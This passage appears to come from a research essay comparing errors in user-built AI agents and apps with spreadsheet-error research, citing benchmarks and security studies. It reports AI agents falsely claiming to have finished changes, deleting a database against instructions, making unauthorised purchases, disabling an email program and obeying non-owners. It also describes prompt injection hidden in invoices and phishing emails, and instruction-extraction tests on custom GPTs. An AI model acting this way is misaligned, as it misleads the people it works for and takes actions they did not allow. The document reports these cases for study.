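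Most of the app worked. It rejected duplicate pupils and schools, and when a teacher enrolled children in a class, it offered only those who were old enough and not already enrolled that year. It could also copy a whole class into another. The database was well designed, and the text was in excellent Romanian.

The two authors then spent more than 24 hours testing the app and found errors that a quick trial would probably have missed. The calendar control blocked birth dates before 2013, as the specification required, but users could still type in any date. Correcting a pupil's birth date did not update the pupil's age. A summary of trips showed its figures under the wrong headings because the app had added an untitled column. The app also accepted a trip to a monastery in the year 1. The specification had no rule against that, but the authors thought the AI should have inferred one.

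Google AI Studio's description of the app listed the birth-date rules as implemented. Mancas and Mancas conclude that the code enforces all the requested rules, although they list typed dates as an exception.

The teacher succeeded, but she had expert help. Her co-author, Christian Mancas, is a database specialist who added four technical requirements to the specification and tested the database design. For comparison, he also built a version in Microsoft Access in about four hours. Few office workers are likely to write such a careful specification or spend the equivalent of three working days testing.

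### Can AI build a reliable agent from a business user's description?

A more capable AI might also do the specialist's part, by interviewing the user and then building and testing the agent itself. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on this job. Each model interviewed a simulated business user, another AI that had the company's rules but gave details only when asked. The model then explored the company's data, built an agent and submitted it for testing on new data. One of the seven tasks, reviewing supplier invoices against contracts and company policy, is similar to the clerk's.

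The best overall score was 59.1%, for Claude Opus 5 working in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. This measure is stricter than ordinary accuracy because each model built every agent three times, and each test case received the lowest of the three agents' scores. If three agents each handled 80% of cases correctly and their failures were independent, they would score 0.8³, or 51%. A typical agent from Opus 5 would therefore score higher than 59.1% on its own, but a user who has only one agent can't tell whether it is typical.

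Srivastava and colleagues also asked two people to attempt each task. The people had about four hours and could use Claude Opus 4.8 as an assistant. The table compares their scores with the average for agents that Opus 4.8 built alone and with the stricter score for Opus 5.

| Task | Opus 5, lowest of three | Opus 4.8 alone, average | Two people with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review supplier invoices | 82% | 72% | 99%, 99% |
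| Answer questions from customer records | 74% | 65% | 51%, 70% |
| Summarise customer calls | 70% | 64% | 45%, 74% |
| Handle airline bookings | 66% | 61% | 56%, 68% |
| Find policy violations in documents | 54% | 35% | 43%, 66% |
| Make slide decks | 44% | 70% | 43%, 64% |
| Help bank customers | 24% | 9% | 9%, 21% |

Across the seven tasks, the people averaged 58% and Opus 4.8 alone averaged 54%, so several of these agents are hard for anyone to build. The Opus 4.8 average is somewhat inflated because it covers only successful builds. Invoice review was easy for the people but not reliably easy for the AI, and the three agents that Opus 4.8 built for it differed widely in quality. With Opus 5, the strict score for invoices was 97% in one set-up and 26% in another that differed only in an added self-improvement step. That step had no detectable effect over all tasks, so much of the difference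 may come from chance variation between builds. The invoice score also includes marks for explaining each decision, so it is not simply the share of invoices that the agent judged correctly.

Part of the difficulty was finding out what the user wanted. Opus 5 obtained 65% of the relevant requirements from the simulated user, more than any other model, while the people obtained 83%. The clerk may not think to mention that some suppliers bill freight separately, and if the model never asks, the agent it builds will have an omission error.

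The models' own tests were also too easy. In the runs where a model had to write tests and use them to improve its agent, 86 of 132 builds reached a nearly perfect score on those tests, which had a median of only 7.5 cases. With Opus 4.8, these improvements raised scores by an average of 16.9 points on the model's own tests but 3.2 points on the benchmark's tests. Srivastava and colleagues also had the simulated user press for shortcuts. The models mostly resisted open pushback, but in every case that could be scored, they gave in when the user asked them to drop a validation step.

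These scores will probably be out of date soon. In the benchmark's own set-up, the best result was 39.9% for Opus 4.8 and 55.7% for Opus 5, and Srivastava and colleagues did not test the newer Opus 5.5. A larger uncertainty is whether a simulated user behaves like a real clerk, who may not know all the rules or may describe them inconsistently.

### How often agents fail at office tasks

Benchmarks of ready-made agents come closest to measuring a per-run error rate. *OfficePrism* (November 2026) is a benchmark of office work across business functions. The best system tested, which used the model Kimi K3, failed 101 of 420 tasks, or 24%. To pass, an agent had to give the right answer and make the right changes in the company's database. Writing to the wrong record or entering a wrong value made up 60% of the causes of database failures, and never making the required change made up another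 28%. For the clerk, these errors would mean paying the wrong supplier or the wrong amount, or not paying at all.

Each task has many steps, so a failure rate of 24% per task can't be compared directly with the 1% to 5% of single actions that people get wrong. By the formula for compounding errors, a system that made ten independent decisions per task and got 2.7% of them wrong would fail 24% of tasks. The number ten is only illustrative, but the example shows that an agent could be about as accurate as a person at each step and still fail often.

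*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) measures misconduct as well as mistakes. In its October results, Claude Opus 5.5 broke a rule in 22% of runs. The most common violation across all the models was falsely claiming to have made a change, which happened in 290 of the 918 runs with violations. A customer or colleague then believes the work is finished when the record hasn't changed. Good results in one department are weak evidence about another, because models that never failed with refunds or patient-record tickets often failed with confidential fields or with documents the testers had planted, and Opus 5.5 had the opposite pattern.

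As with spreadsheets, the rate depends on what counts as an error. Opus 5.5 had a violation rate of 17% in the first scoring and 22% after the researchers settled some unclear cases. The benchmark includes situations designed to provoke violations, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary office work.

User-built agents could do better or worse than these ready-made ones. A builder can choose a narrow, repetitive task and adjust the instructions until the usual cases work, which should lower the error rate. But the builder's instructions can also be wrong or incomplete, which adds to the model's own errors. Without a field audit, there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

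### Security flaws in vibe-coded apps

Software can work and still be insecure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* used 186 professional programming tasks on which human programmers had earlier introduced security flaws. With Claude 4 Sonnet, a model that is now old, 57% of the solutions worked but only 11.8% were secure.

For live apps, the nearest equivalent to a spreadsheet audit is a security study by Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They collected 9,041 open-source apps made with Claude Code or Lovable, accepting an app only if AI had written the first version, at least 90% of the code and at least 90% of the recorded changes. They then randomly sampled 200 of the web apps that were online. AI auditors examined each app's code four times, and another AI tested whether the suspected flaws could be exploited on the live site. A flaw counted only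 if two researchers then independently confirmed it.

Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability. The researchers found 1,186 vulnerabilities in all and rated about two-thirds of them high or critical. The most common type, found in 64% of the apps, was a missing or faulty check on who may see or change data. One app let in anyone who entered a registered e-mail address; its login code included a comment that password verification still had to be added.

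The 91% for apps is close to the 94% for spreadsheets, and size helps to explain both. The apps had only 0.41 vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code, but the median app in the full collection had more than 8,000 lines. Apps with up to 5,000 lines averaged about two vulnerabilities, and those with more than 20,000 lines averaged about twelve.

More than half of the vulnerabilities (55.5%) came from a security requirement the user had not stated, such as storing passwords in scrambled form. Spreadsheet researchers would call these omission errors, and a builder without security training would not know what to ask for. But Deng and colleagues selected apps by how much of the code AI had written, regardless of who had asked for it. Many Claude Code users are programmers, so 91% is not strictly a rate for non-engineers.

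To see whether newer models and better prompts would help, Deng and colleagues recreated the situations that had produced 70 of the vulnerabilities and gave the same jobs to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. With a short prompt, the middle model reproduced the flaw in 25.7% of runs. The strongest model did no better, at 26.2%, and the weakest did worse, at 39.5%. Adding that the code should be ready for production cut the middle model's rate to 11.0%. Detailed technical instructions raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the model followed them literally and used less of its own judgement. These rates overstate how often an ordinary request would produce a flaw, because the tests only covered situations in which an AI had already failed once.

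Other tests of AI-generated apps have had mixed results. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Tenzai found 69 vulnerabilities in 15 apps, or 4.6 per app, close to the 5.9 in Deng's sample. Speakers at AppSec Day Israel (2026), however, found no exploitable case of two classic attacks in the apps they had built with coding agents. One was SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where the app expects ordinary text. Their explanation was that coding agents do well when standard tools have a built-in defence. Yet 54% of Deng's live apps had some kind of injection flaw, a broader category, so apps that people put online do not always have these defences. Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) examined more than 20,000 apps that a researcher had generated for the purpose. It found that security was improving overall but that several weaknesses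 remained very common.

### Scans of apps on the public web

Security companies have also scanned far larger numbers of apps, but less thoroughly. Escape's *Methodology*, published in October 2025, reports more than 2,000 vulnerabilities in 5,600 vibe-coded apps. Escape also found more than 400 exposed secrets, such as access keys, and 175 cases of exposed personal data, including medical records and bank account numbers. Most of the apps came from Lovable, and Escape found many of them through launch directories and online forums, so the sample favours apps that their makers promote.

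Escape did not report what share of the apps had a vulnerability. It found an average of about 0.4 vulnerabilities per app, but a few apps could account for many of them. Deng's average was roughly fifteen times as high, which is not surprising, because Escape examined its apps only from outside and avoided any test that might disrupt them. The company calls its results a lower bound. The more thorough spreadsheet audits also found far more errors.

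A later scan looked for company data that anyone could open in a browser. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), the Israeli security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with four tools, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. Axios verified several cases, including internal financial information from a Brazilian bank and a health company's app with details of clinical trials across the United Kingdom. This is especially relevant to office workers who build apps, because Red Access came across the assets while investigating employees' unauthorised use of AI.

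Accounts of the scan differ on what the 5,000 figure counts. *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that roughly 5,000 assets looked corporate and that more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. PPC Land, summarising a WIRED report, describes more than 5,000 apps with essentially no security controls, close to 2,000 of which appeared to expose private data. The share of all assets with sensitive data is therefore about 0.5% on the lower count and 1.3% on the higher one. Neither is an error rate for business apps, because the 380,000 assets include personal projects and pages that their makers meant to be public.

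The companies behind the tools objected to the findings. Replit's chief executive told Axios that users choose whether an app is public and can change the setting with one click. Base44 said Red Access had withheld the web addresses needed to check the claims, and that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. Red Access did not respond to either point in the article, but its researchers said some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed the setting. A builder who never thought about access could therefore publish a company's data without deciding to.

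### Security flaws in user-built agents

The largest study of something close to user-built agents is *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025). Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, files and connections to other services. The researchers sent test prompts to custom GPTs in OpenAI's public store to see whether a user could make them reveal their builders' instructions or produce material they should refuse to produce. More than 95% lacked adequate protection, and over 90% revealed their instructions.

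The study reports a sample of 14,904 custom GPTs, but its results by category imply that the researchers tested about 4,650, which is still a large sample. A more serious limitation is that the builders did not cause all of the weaknesses. OpenAI's own models, up to ChatGPT-4.5, failed some of the same tests, though they were generally more secure than the custom versions. The models have also changed since then. Because the tests measured resistance to manipulation, a custom GPT could fail all of them and still give correct answers to every honest user.

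In February 2026 Microsoft published a list of ten misconfigurations that its security researchers had seen in real Copilot Studio agents. An agent can work well despite these setup mistakes. Some agents did not require a login, so anyone with the link could use them and perhaps reach internal information. Builders sometimes switched the login off for a test or thought it was optional. Other builders shared an agent with the whole company because that was quicker than choosing the people who needed it.

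A less obvious mistake is to let an agent run with its builder's credentials, so that everyone who uses it acts with the builder's permissions. If the clerk set up the invoice agent this way and shared it with the sales department, a salesperson without access to the payment system could schedule a payment through the agent, and the system would record it as the clerk's. Copilot Studio now uses each user's own credentials by default and warns builders who change the setting.

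These mistakes tend to occur together. In Microsoft's example, someone on a support team connects a help-desk agent to a company database so it can look up customers, and decides it needs no login because only colleagues will use it. That simple agent has more than half of the ten misconfigurations. The list also includes passwords written into an agent's instructions and agents whose owners have left the company.

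Microsoft lists types of misconfiguration but doesn't say how common each one is, such as what share of agents have no login. The list includes search queries that a company's security team can run to find misconfigured agents among its own. The company could then divide the number of agents each query finds by its total number of agents to get a rate for each misconfiguration, but this would not measure how often those agents give wrong results.

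## How do an agent's failures differ from a spreadsheet's?

Spreadsheet research predicts that builders will get a few percent of an agent's rules wrong, so most sizable agents will contain an error. But this prediction is based on fixed formulas, and an agent can also fail in ways that a formula can't. Most of the differences make the forecast too low. The main exceptions are that builders make fewer mechanical slips when they write in plain English, and that good models catch some mistakes, including their own.

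### Build-time and run-time errors

A build-time error is a mistake in what the builder made, such as a wrong rule in the clerk's instructions. A run-time error is a mistake on one invoice even though the instructions are right, such as reading 1,180 as 1,780. Spreadsheets have mostly build-time errors, because Excel does the same arithmetic correctly every time. People do type in wrong data each month, but the audits mainly examined formulas. Cell error rates therefore predict only an agent's build-time errors, and its run-time errors are additional.

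Suppose the clerk instructs the agent to pay the full invoice total, but a few suppliers have already received a deposit. If this affects 3% of the 400 monthly invoices, an agent that always applies the rule will make 12 wrong payments a month, or 72 in six months, unless someone intercepts them. Correcting the rule once prevents all further errors of this kind, and the clerk can find the past ones by looking up those suppliers.

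Run-time errors accumulate within a task. Suppose an invoice takes 20 steps, the agent gets each step wrong 2% of the time, the errors are independent, and any error spoils the invoice. The agent then gets 0.98²⁰, or 67%, of invoices right. If it repairs 80% of its errors without adding new ones, the error rate per step falls to 0.4% and it gets 92% of invoices right. With 400 invoices a month, that reduces failures from 133 to 31.

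These numbers are illustrative. As with spreadsheets, the errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a blurred scan that causes one misreading will probably cause others.

If the agent failed on 33% of invoices, the clerk's trial of twenty would almost certainly reveal the problem. But the trial would more likely than not include no invoices that the deposit rule affects. Frequent run-time errors are therefore likely to show up before the agent goes into use, while a wrong rule for rare cases can easily go unnoticed.

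### What the builder left unsaid

An agent's instructions contain no cell references, and wrong references made up a third of the separate errors in Powell's audit, so the forecast is too high in this respect. But the instructions are written in sentences, which can be ambiguous in a way that formulas can't.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, use the term "requirement gap" for the difference between what people want from software and the requirements they have written down. They are concerned with AI agents that write code, but the gap can arise in a page of office instructions in the same four ways:

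- **Omission:** the clerk forgets to say that the agent must not pay the same invoice twice.
- **Ambiguity:** the amounts must "match", but the clerk doesn't say whether a difference of a few cents matters.
- **Conflict:** one instruction is to pay on the due date and another is to wait for the goods, and the goods are late.
- **Change:** the company adopts a new payment policy, and the old instruction is now wrong.

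People often don't state everything they want. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which people asked to pass on a complete instruction through a chat included every detail only 34% of the time. Krentsel and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to judge a concrete result than to state the general rule. A manager may not realise that large refunds need approval until an agent has paid out a four-figure one.

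This matters less in a single chat, because the user can keep rewording the prompt until one answer is good enough. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) contrasts this with instructions that run inside an application, which have to work for every user. Its example is a trip advisor whose developer specified the task and the tone but never mentioned visas, so a traveller might be refused entry at the border. Similarly, the clerk's instructions have to work for every invoice.

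Spreadsheet researchers would call such a gap an omission error. A cost left out of a spreadsheet stays missing, but an agent has to do something with the invoice in front of it, so it guesses. A model that has learned ordinary accounting practice may well flag a duplicate invoice without being told to, but it is much less likely to guess a rule that only this company has. It may also invent a rule nobody asked for. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an agent that silently drops duplicate refund requests.

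Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when instructions are incomplete in *AM-Bench*. They took 48 computer tasks, such as setting access permissions or writing a report from access logs, and made one kind of information at a time ambiguous or missing. They tested five models, each in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), and ran every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. The table gives the results for missing information.

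| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The agents usually left the task unfinished when the goal was missing, which a user would notice. When the restrictions were missing, they finished as often as ever but broke a restriction in 95% of runs, which is the pattern of a silent failure. If the clerk never says that only the purchasing department may change a supplier's bank details, an agent that updates them from an invoice will seem thorough.

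The 95% overstates the problem in ordinary work, because Huang and colleagues deliberately supplied tools that would break the restrictions and judged the agents by rules they had not received. The contrast between a missing goal and a missing restriction is more informative than either rate. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found something similar in agents that write research reports. Given a vague question, these agents may answer a different question than the user meant, with good citations and usually no sign that information was missing.

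The forecast from spreadsheet research is probably too low for rules specific to one company. The field audits missed most omissions, and an agent can take action without a rule that its builder left out.

### Results that vary between runs

A spreadsheet that gives the right total for a set of inputs will give the same total for those inputs next month, but an agent that handled twenty trial invoices correctly may get one of them wrong the next time.

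*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models five times on each of 191 tasks in research and customer service. It scored each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that got an invoice right in four runs out of five would score 0.36. All the models had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could also change the result, much more so for some models than others.

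Unclear instructions cause some of the variation. In Huang's tests with incomplete or ambiguous instructions, the model with the highest average success rate succeeded at least once in three tries in 39.9% of cases but all three times in only 11.0%. Clearer instructions help, but *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that agents may still behave differently from run to run when the task is clearly specified, possibly because they choose a different plan each time.

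An agent's output can vary between runs on the same input. This adds errors that Excel doesn't make, so a forecast of agent errors based on spreadsheets is too low. Variation can also reveal errors, because if two runs on the same invoice disagree, at least one must be wrong, whereas a spreadsheet with a wrong formula gives the same wrong answer every time.

### Actions and access rights

A person decides what to do with the number a spreadsheet produces, but the clerk's agent schedules the payment itself. This doesn't add errors, but it removes a chance for someone to catch them, so a forecast of harm based on spreadsheets is too low.

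Some of an agent's actions are hard or impossible to undo. Rabanser and colleagues cite two well-known cases. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation. In the researchers' own customer-service tests, the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund.

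A person would probably look twice before making an unusually large payment, but an agent may not. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent configurations on vague instructions for managing computer systems. Agents acted on the wrong thing mainly because the target was unclear, as it would be in accounts if two suppliers had nearly the same name. Cues about how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect on the agents' behaviour.

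A wrong formula spoils only the results that depend on it, but an agent's mistake can affect anything its account can change. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with six agents and trying to make them fail. The agents had their own e-mail accounts and very broad control of their computers. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners and disclosed sensitive information. One agent, trying to keep a secret, had no tool for deleting e-mail, so it disabled its entire e-mail program without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases an agent reported that a task was complete when it wasn't.

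The study shows that such failures can happen, but not how often they would happen in an office. The researchers were looking for them and had given the agents far more access than an invoice agent needs. The agents also resisted some attacks, including a request to help forge an e-mail.

### Text from outsiders

Text from a supplier can't change what a spreadsheet's formulas do, unless it comes in a file with malicious macros. A language model receives both its builder's instructions and a supplier's invoice as text, and may follow an instruction that somebody has hidden in the invoice. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Spreadsheet cell error rates don't include anything like it, so the forecast based on them is too low by whatever prompt injection adds.

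Fraudsters are already trying prompt injection on accounts departments. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Sublime Security observed in October 2026. The e-mails carried false invoices for about $88,000 and mostly went to financial controllers. They also contained text, invisible to human readers, aimed at AI agents that read e-mail. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda, another security company, has found phishing e-mails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants. The clerk's agent is an obvious target because anyone who knows the address of the accounts mailbox can send it text.

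Newer models resist these attacks better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests using 1,810 attacks selected by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Such figures describe test environments, not the probability of a real breach, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out about an earlier set. The real probability also depends on how many hidden instructions a company receives, which may be none, or hundreds if a fraudster is persistent.

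### Drift and failures after launch

Spreadsheets usually go wrong because someone edits them or because the business changes and they no longer match it. An agent can also drift, meaning that its behaviour changes when its model, data or connections change, even if nobody edits the agent.

Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, argue that an agent looks to its users like a finished document but, like an online service, depends on components that change. They describe the legal department of a major aerospace company, where an agent built by non-engineers had begun to handle sensitive work. When someone asked how anyone would notice if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would be alerted, nobody could answer. The builders were experts in their own field but had never had a reason to learn how to keep software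 reliable. Levy and Berger do not report that this agent failed, so the case is evidence that a safeguard was missing but can't be used to estimate an error rate.

They propose nine classes of failure. The table applies each class to the clerk's agent, with invented examples, and adds the nearest spreadsheet equivalent.

| Failure class | The invoice agent | Nearest spreadsheet equivalent |
|---|---|---|
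| Model dependency | The provider replaces the model, and the new one interprets "match" more loosely | None close |
| Tool invocation | The payment system renames a field, and the agent's requests fail | A broken link to another program |
| Retrieval | The agent checks invoices against an old copy of the order records | A link to an outdated file |
| Permission and credential | The agent's access to the order records expires | A linked file that the user can no longer open |
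| Output contract | The agent starts writing 3 April as 04/03, and the payment system takes it for 4 March | A column moves, and another sheet picks up the wrong one |
| Workflow and scheduling | The nightly run stops, and invoices go unpaid | Nobody updates the monthly figures |
| Semantic degradation | The payment schedule still looks normal, but the agent accepts worse and worse matches | None close |
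| Ownership | The clerk changes jobs, and nobody else maintains the agent | The builder leaves, and nobody understands the formulas |
| Governance | Payment rules change, but the agent is on nobody's list of things to update | The same |

Seven of the nine failures have a fairly close equivalent in the problems that organisations already have with spreadsheets. The two new ones involve the model, and both can leave the output looking normal.

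Levy and Berger built the taxonomy by reasoning, not by counting failures, so it doesn't show which failures are common. They took most of the classes from research on DevOps, the practice of developing and running software as one continuous process, and added ownership and governance because of what they had seen in the legal department. They do not claim that the taxonomy is complete.

There is some direct evidence that models change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Much of the drop occurred because the later version put extra formatting marks around its code. A person could have removed the marks in seconds, but a program that expected plain code would have failed, which in Levy and Berger's terms is an output-contract failure.

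A small difference between two months may be normal variation rather than drift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Chen et al., 2026) reports that when the same model versions were asked the same questions again, the answers disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. A builder who tests an agent once in May and once in June can't tell a slight decline from this variation.

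A more recent case involves a date-stamped version of GPT-4o, which builders might choose because they expect it to stay the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports running the same experiment on it eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. The effect under study was strong in May and exactly zero in every June run. The researchers checked that the procedure and the model's name were the same, and concluded that an unannounced update was the only plausible explanation. But a technical fault in the June runs could also have produced eight exact zeros, and this is only one case.

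Companies often have procedures for approving changes to their own systems. *Recursive Governance* (2026) argues that these would not catch a new model version, because the provider makes the change. The clerk might not even know about it. Drift therefore makes the spreadsheet forecast too low for agents that have run for a long time. The size of the correction is unknown, because nobody seems to have measured how often drift affects user-built agents.

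### Fewer slips, more questions and newer models

Changing an agent's model can also reduce its failures. OpenAI tested its models in simulated office software with deliberately ambiguous instructions and easily confused files. Harmful unintended outcomes, such as disclosing data, occurred in 18.8% of runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4% with GPT-6 Astra. The rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 6.8%, and the rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% to zero.

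The gain is smaller with the confirmation policy that OpenAI also gives the model by default, which tells it when to stop and ask for approval. The overall rates were then 8.0% for the older model and 3.0% for the newer one, and the rates for unauthorised transactions were 7.4% and 4.3%. OpenAI ran these tests on its own products, and the tests are harder than most office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers newer models.

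Rabanser and colleagues found less improvement. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose moderately in customer service and hardly at all in open-ended research tasks. But that measure left out rule violations, which had also fallen markedly in recent models. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, because models have become much less likely to break rules but only a little more likely to do the same task the same way twice. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it can't show whether later ones are more consistent.

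An agent can also ask its builder what an instruction means, which a formula cannot do. In Huang's study, agents given unclear instructions asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the four harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth. Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that runs in which the agent asked a question would succeed as often as the same system did with full instructions. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing. This is plausibly because an agent can't continue without a goal but has no reason to stop for a restriction it doesn't know about.

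How often agents ask questions also depends on the setup. Shapira and colleagues were surprised that their agents kept requesting detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own. Questions would be useful to the clerk during the trial, but an agent that asked about every tenth invoice would leave the clerk with 40 questions a month.

Agents can also test their own work, but in experiments by Srivastava and colleagues, the tests they wrote were too easy. Krentsel and colleagues explain why adding more AI reviewers may not solve this. A second agent can catch ordinary slips and suspicious shortcuts, but if it works from the same instructions, it can't detect what the builder left out. Self-checking is therefore more useful against run-time errors, like the 80% of slips repaired in the earlier illustration, than against wrong or missing rules. The spreadsheet forecast may be too high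 for slips, and increasingly so as models improve, but there is little reason to lower it for the builder's misunderstandings.

### One mistake in thousands of agents

People building spreadsheets make different slips in different places, whereas a thousand agents that run on the same model may all misread the same kind of invoice. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces this argument to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who studied decision-makers that share one scoring rule. The rule can look best to each of them, but they then fail on the same cases, and the overall outcome can be worse than with independent judges who make more random errors.

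Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of making a particular error. If the chances are independent, about ten agents will make it, and almost never more than twenty-five. If the error depends entirely on a shared model, there is a 99% chance that none will make it and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. The average is ten in both cases, so a forecast that wrongly assumes independence won't underestimate the average error rate, but it will greatly underestimate the worst month.

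Using models from several companies may help less than one would expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can agree just because some questions are easy and others hard. Forecasting is especially prone to this, since an event that surprises everyone makes even unrelated forecasters wrong in the same direction. The correlations are therefore a poor guide to how often two models would misread the same invoice.

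Human errors can also be shared, because colleagues copy each other's spreadsheets. When thousands of users share an error, somebody is more likely to notice it, and the model's provider may be able to correct it for everyone. But the clerk's mistake about deposits affects only one company, and the provider has no way of knowing that the rule is wrong.

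## Why do builders think their work is correct?

The accounts clerk switched the invoice agent on after a trial of twenty invoices, presumably believing that it worked. People who build spreadsheets tend to be just as confident, and in experiments they have greatly underestimated the chance that they had made a mistake. This is probably because builders see the errors they fix but rarely hear about the ones they miss. The same should be true of people who build agents, although nobody appears to have asked them how likely their agents are to be wrong and then checked.

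### Confidence in spreadsheet experiments

The nine developers in Brown and Gould's 1987 experiment, all IBM professionals with one to five years' experience, said they were "quite confident" on average, although 63% of their 27 spreadsheets contained errors. Kruck and Sheetz report in *Spreadsheet Accuracy Theory* that the developers found the test problems simpler than their usual work, which may have added to their confidence.

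But "quite confident" was the fourth point on a five-point scale, and it's hard to say how far such an answer is from the truth. In the slow-cooker experiment, Panko therefore asked students for a probability, which can be used to measure calibration. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) defines calibration as how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. If well-calibrated builders put the chance of an error at 20%, about a fifth of their spreadsheets should contain one.

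After finishing, each student estimated the probability that their own spreadsheet contained an error. The 35 who worked alone gave an average of 18%, but 86% of them had made an error. The 45 who worked in groups of three gave an average of 13%, and 27% of the groups had made an error. The groups' estimates were closer to their actual error rate because fewer of their spreadsheets had errors, even though students in groups were, if anything, slightly more confident than those who worked alone.

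Panko counts all 35 students who worked alone as overconfident because each put the chance of having made an error below 86%. That is unfair to the five whose spreadsheets were correct, since they may have had good reason to be confident. As a group, the students were still overconfident. Their average estimate of 18% implies that about six had made errors, but 30 had. When Panko later showed one class the results and asked who thought they were among the few with a correct spreadsheet, well over half of those who had worked alone raised their hands.

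People whose spreadsheets are wrong don't seem to find the work any harder than others do. In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko (1996) gave 72 students an earlier version of the wall task, and 27 of them got it wrong. These 27 rated its difficulty 2.1 on average on a five-point scale, while those who got it right rated it 2.3. The two groups also rated their spreadsheet skills about equally. A manager could not have identified the faulty spreadsheets by asking these students how hard the task was or how skilled they were.

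### Where the confidence comes from

In Panko's second experiment, 55 students each built two spreadsheets, a harder version of the slow-cooker forecast and the wall bid. They estimated their chance of making an error before they started and again after they finished. Before they began, 28 of them read a warning that 80% of earlier students had got the forecast wrong and 40% the wall bid.

| | Forecast, no warning | Forecast, warning | Wall, no warning | Wall, warning |
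|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of error, before | 40% | 60% | 34% | 53% |
| Expected chance of error, after | 30% | 52% | 31% | 34% |
| Spreadsheets with a wrong result | 85% | 68% | 52% | 46% |

In all four cases, the students were more confident after building the spreadsheet than before. Panko explains that builders notice and correct some of their errors as they work, and take this as a sign that they are good at catching errors. He cites a ship-handling simulation in which skilled officers repeatedly came dangerously close to other vessels, then became more confident in their skills when they avoided a collision. The clerk may have had a similar experience during the trial, when rewording two instructions fixed the problems that had come up.

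The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it directly. Panko does not compare students who caught many errors with those who caught few, so confidence could also have risen because the students completed a task that had looked difficult on paper.

The table also shows the hard-easy effect, in which people's accuracy falls much more than their confidence as a task gets harder. Among students who had no warning, 85% got the forecast wrong and 52% got the wall wrong. Yet after finishing, they estimated almost the same chance of error for both, 30% and 31%. Builders may therefore be no more worried about a complicated spreadsheet or agent than about a simple one, which matters when deciding which ones need a second look.

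Builders may be overconfident partly because they underestimate how quickly the chance of an error grows with the number of cells. Panko also asked the students how likely they were to make an error in a single cell, and their average answer was 12.5%. He calls this "shockingly low", but it is well above the cell error rates in his own experiments, which were mostly between 1% and 6%. The students went wrong when they judged the whole spreadsheet. The model solution for the forecast had 42 cells, and if each had a 12.5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 99.6%. For the wall, with 25 cells, it would be 96.5%.

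The students were therefore pessimistic about single cells but optimistic about the whole spreadsheet. Some may have used 12.5% just to mean "unlikely". Still, a builder who finds each step of an agent's work fairly reliable could easily be too optimistic about the whole task.

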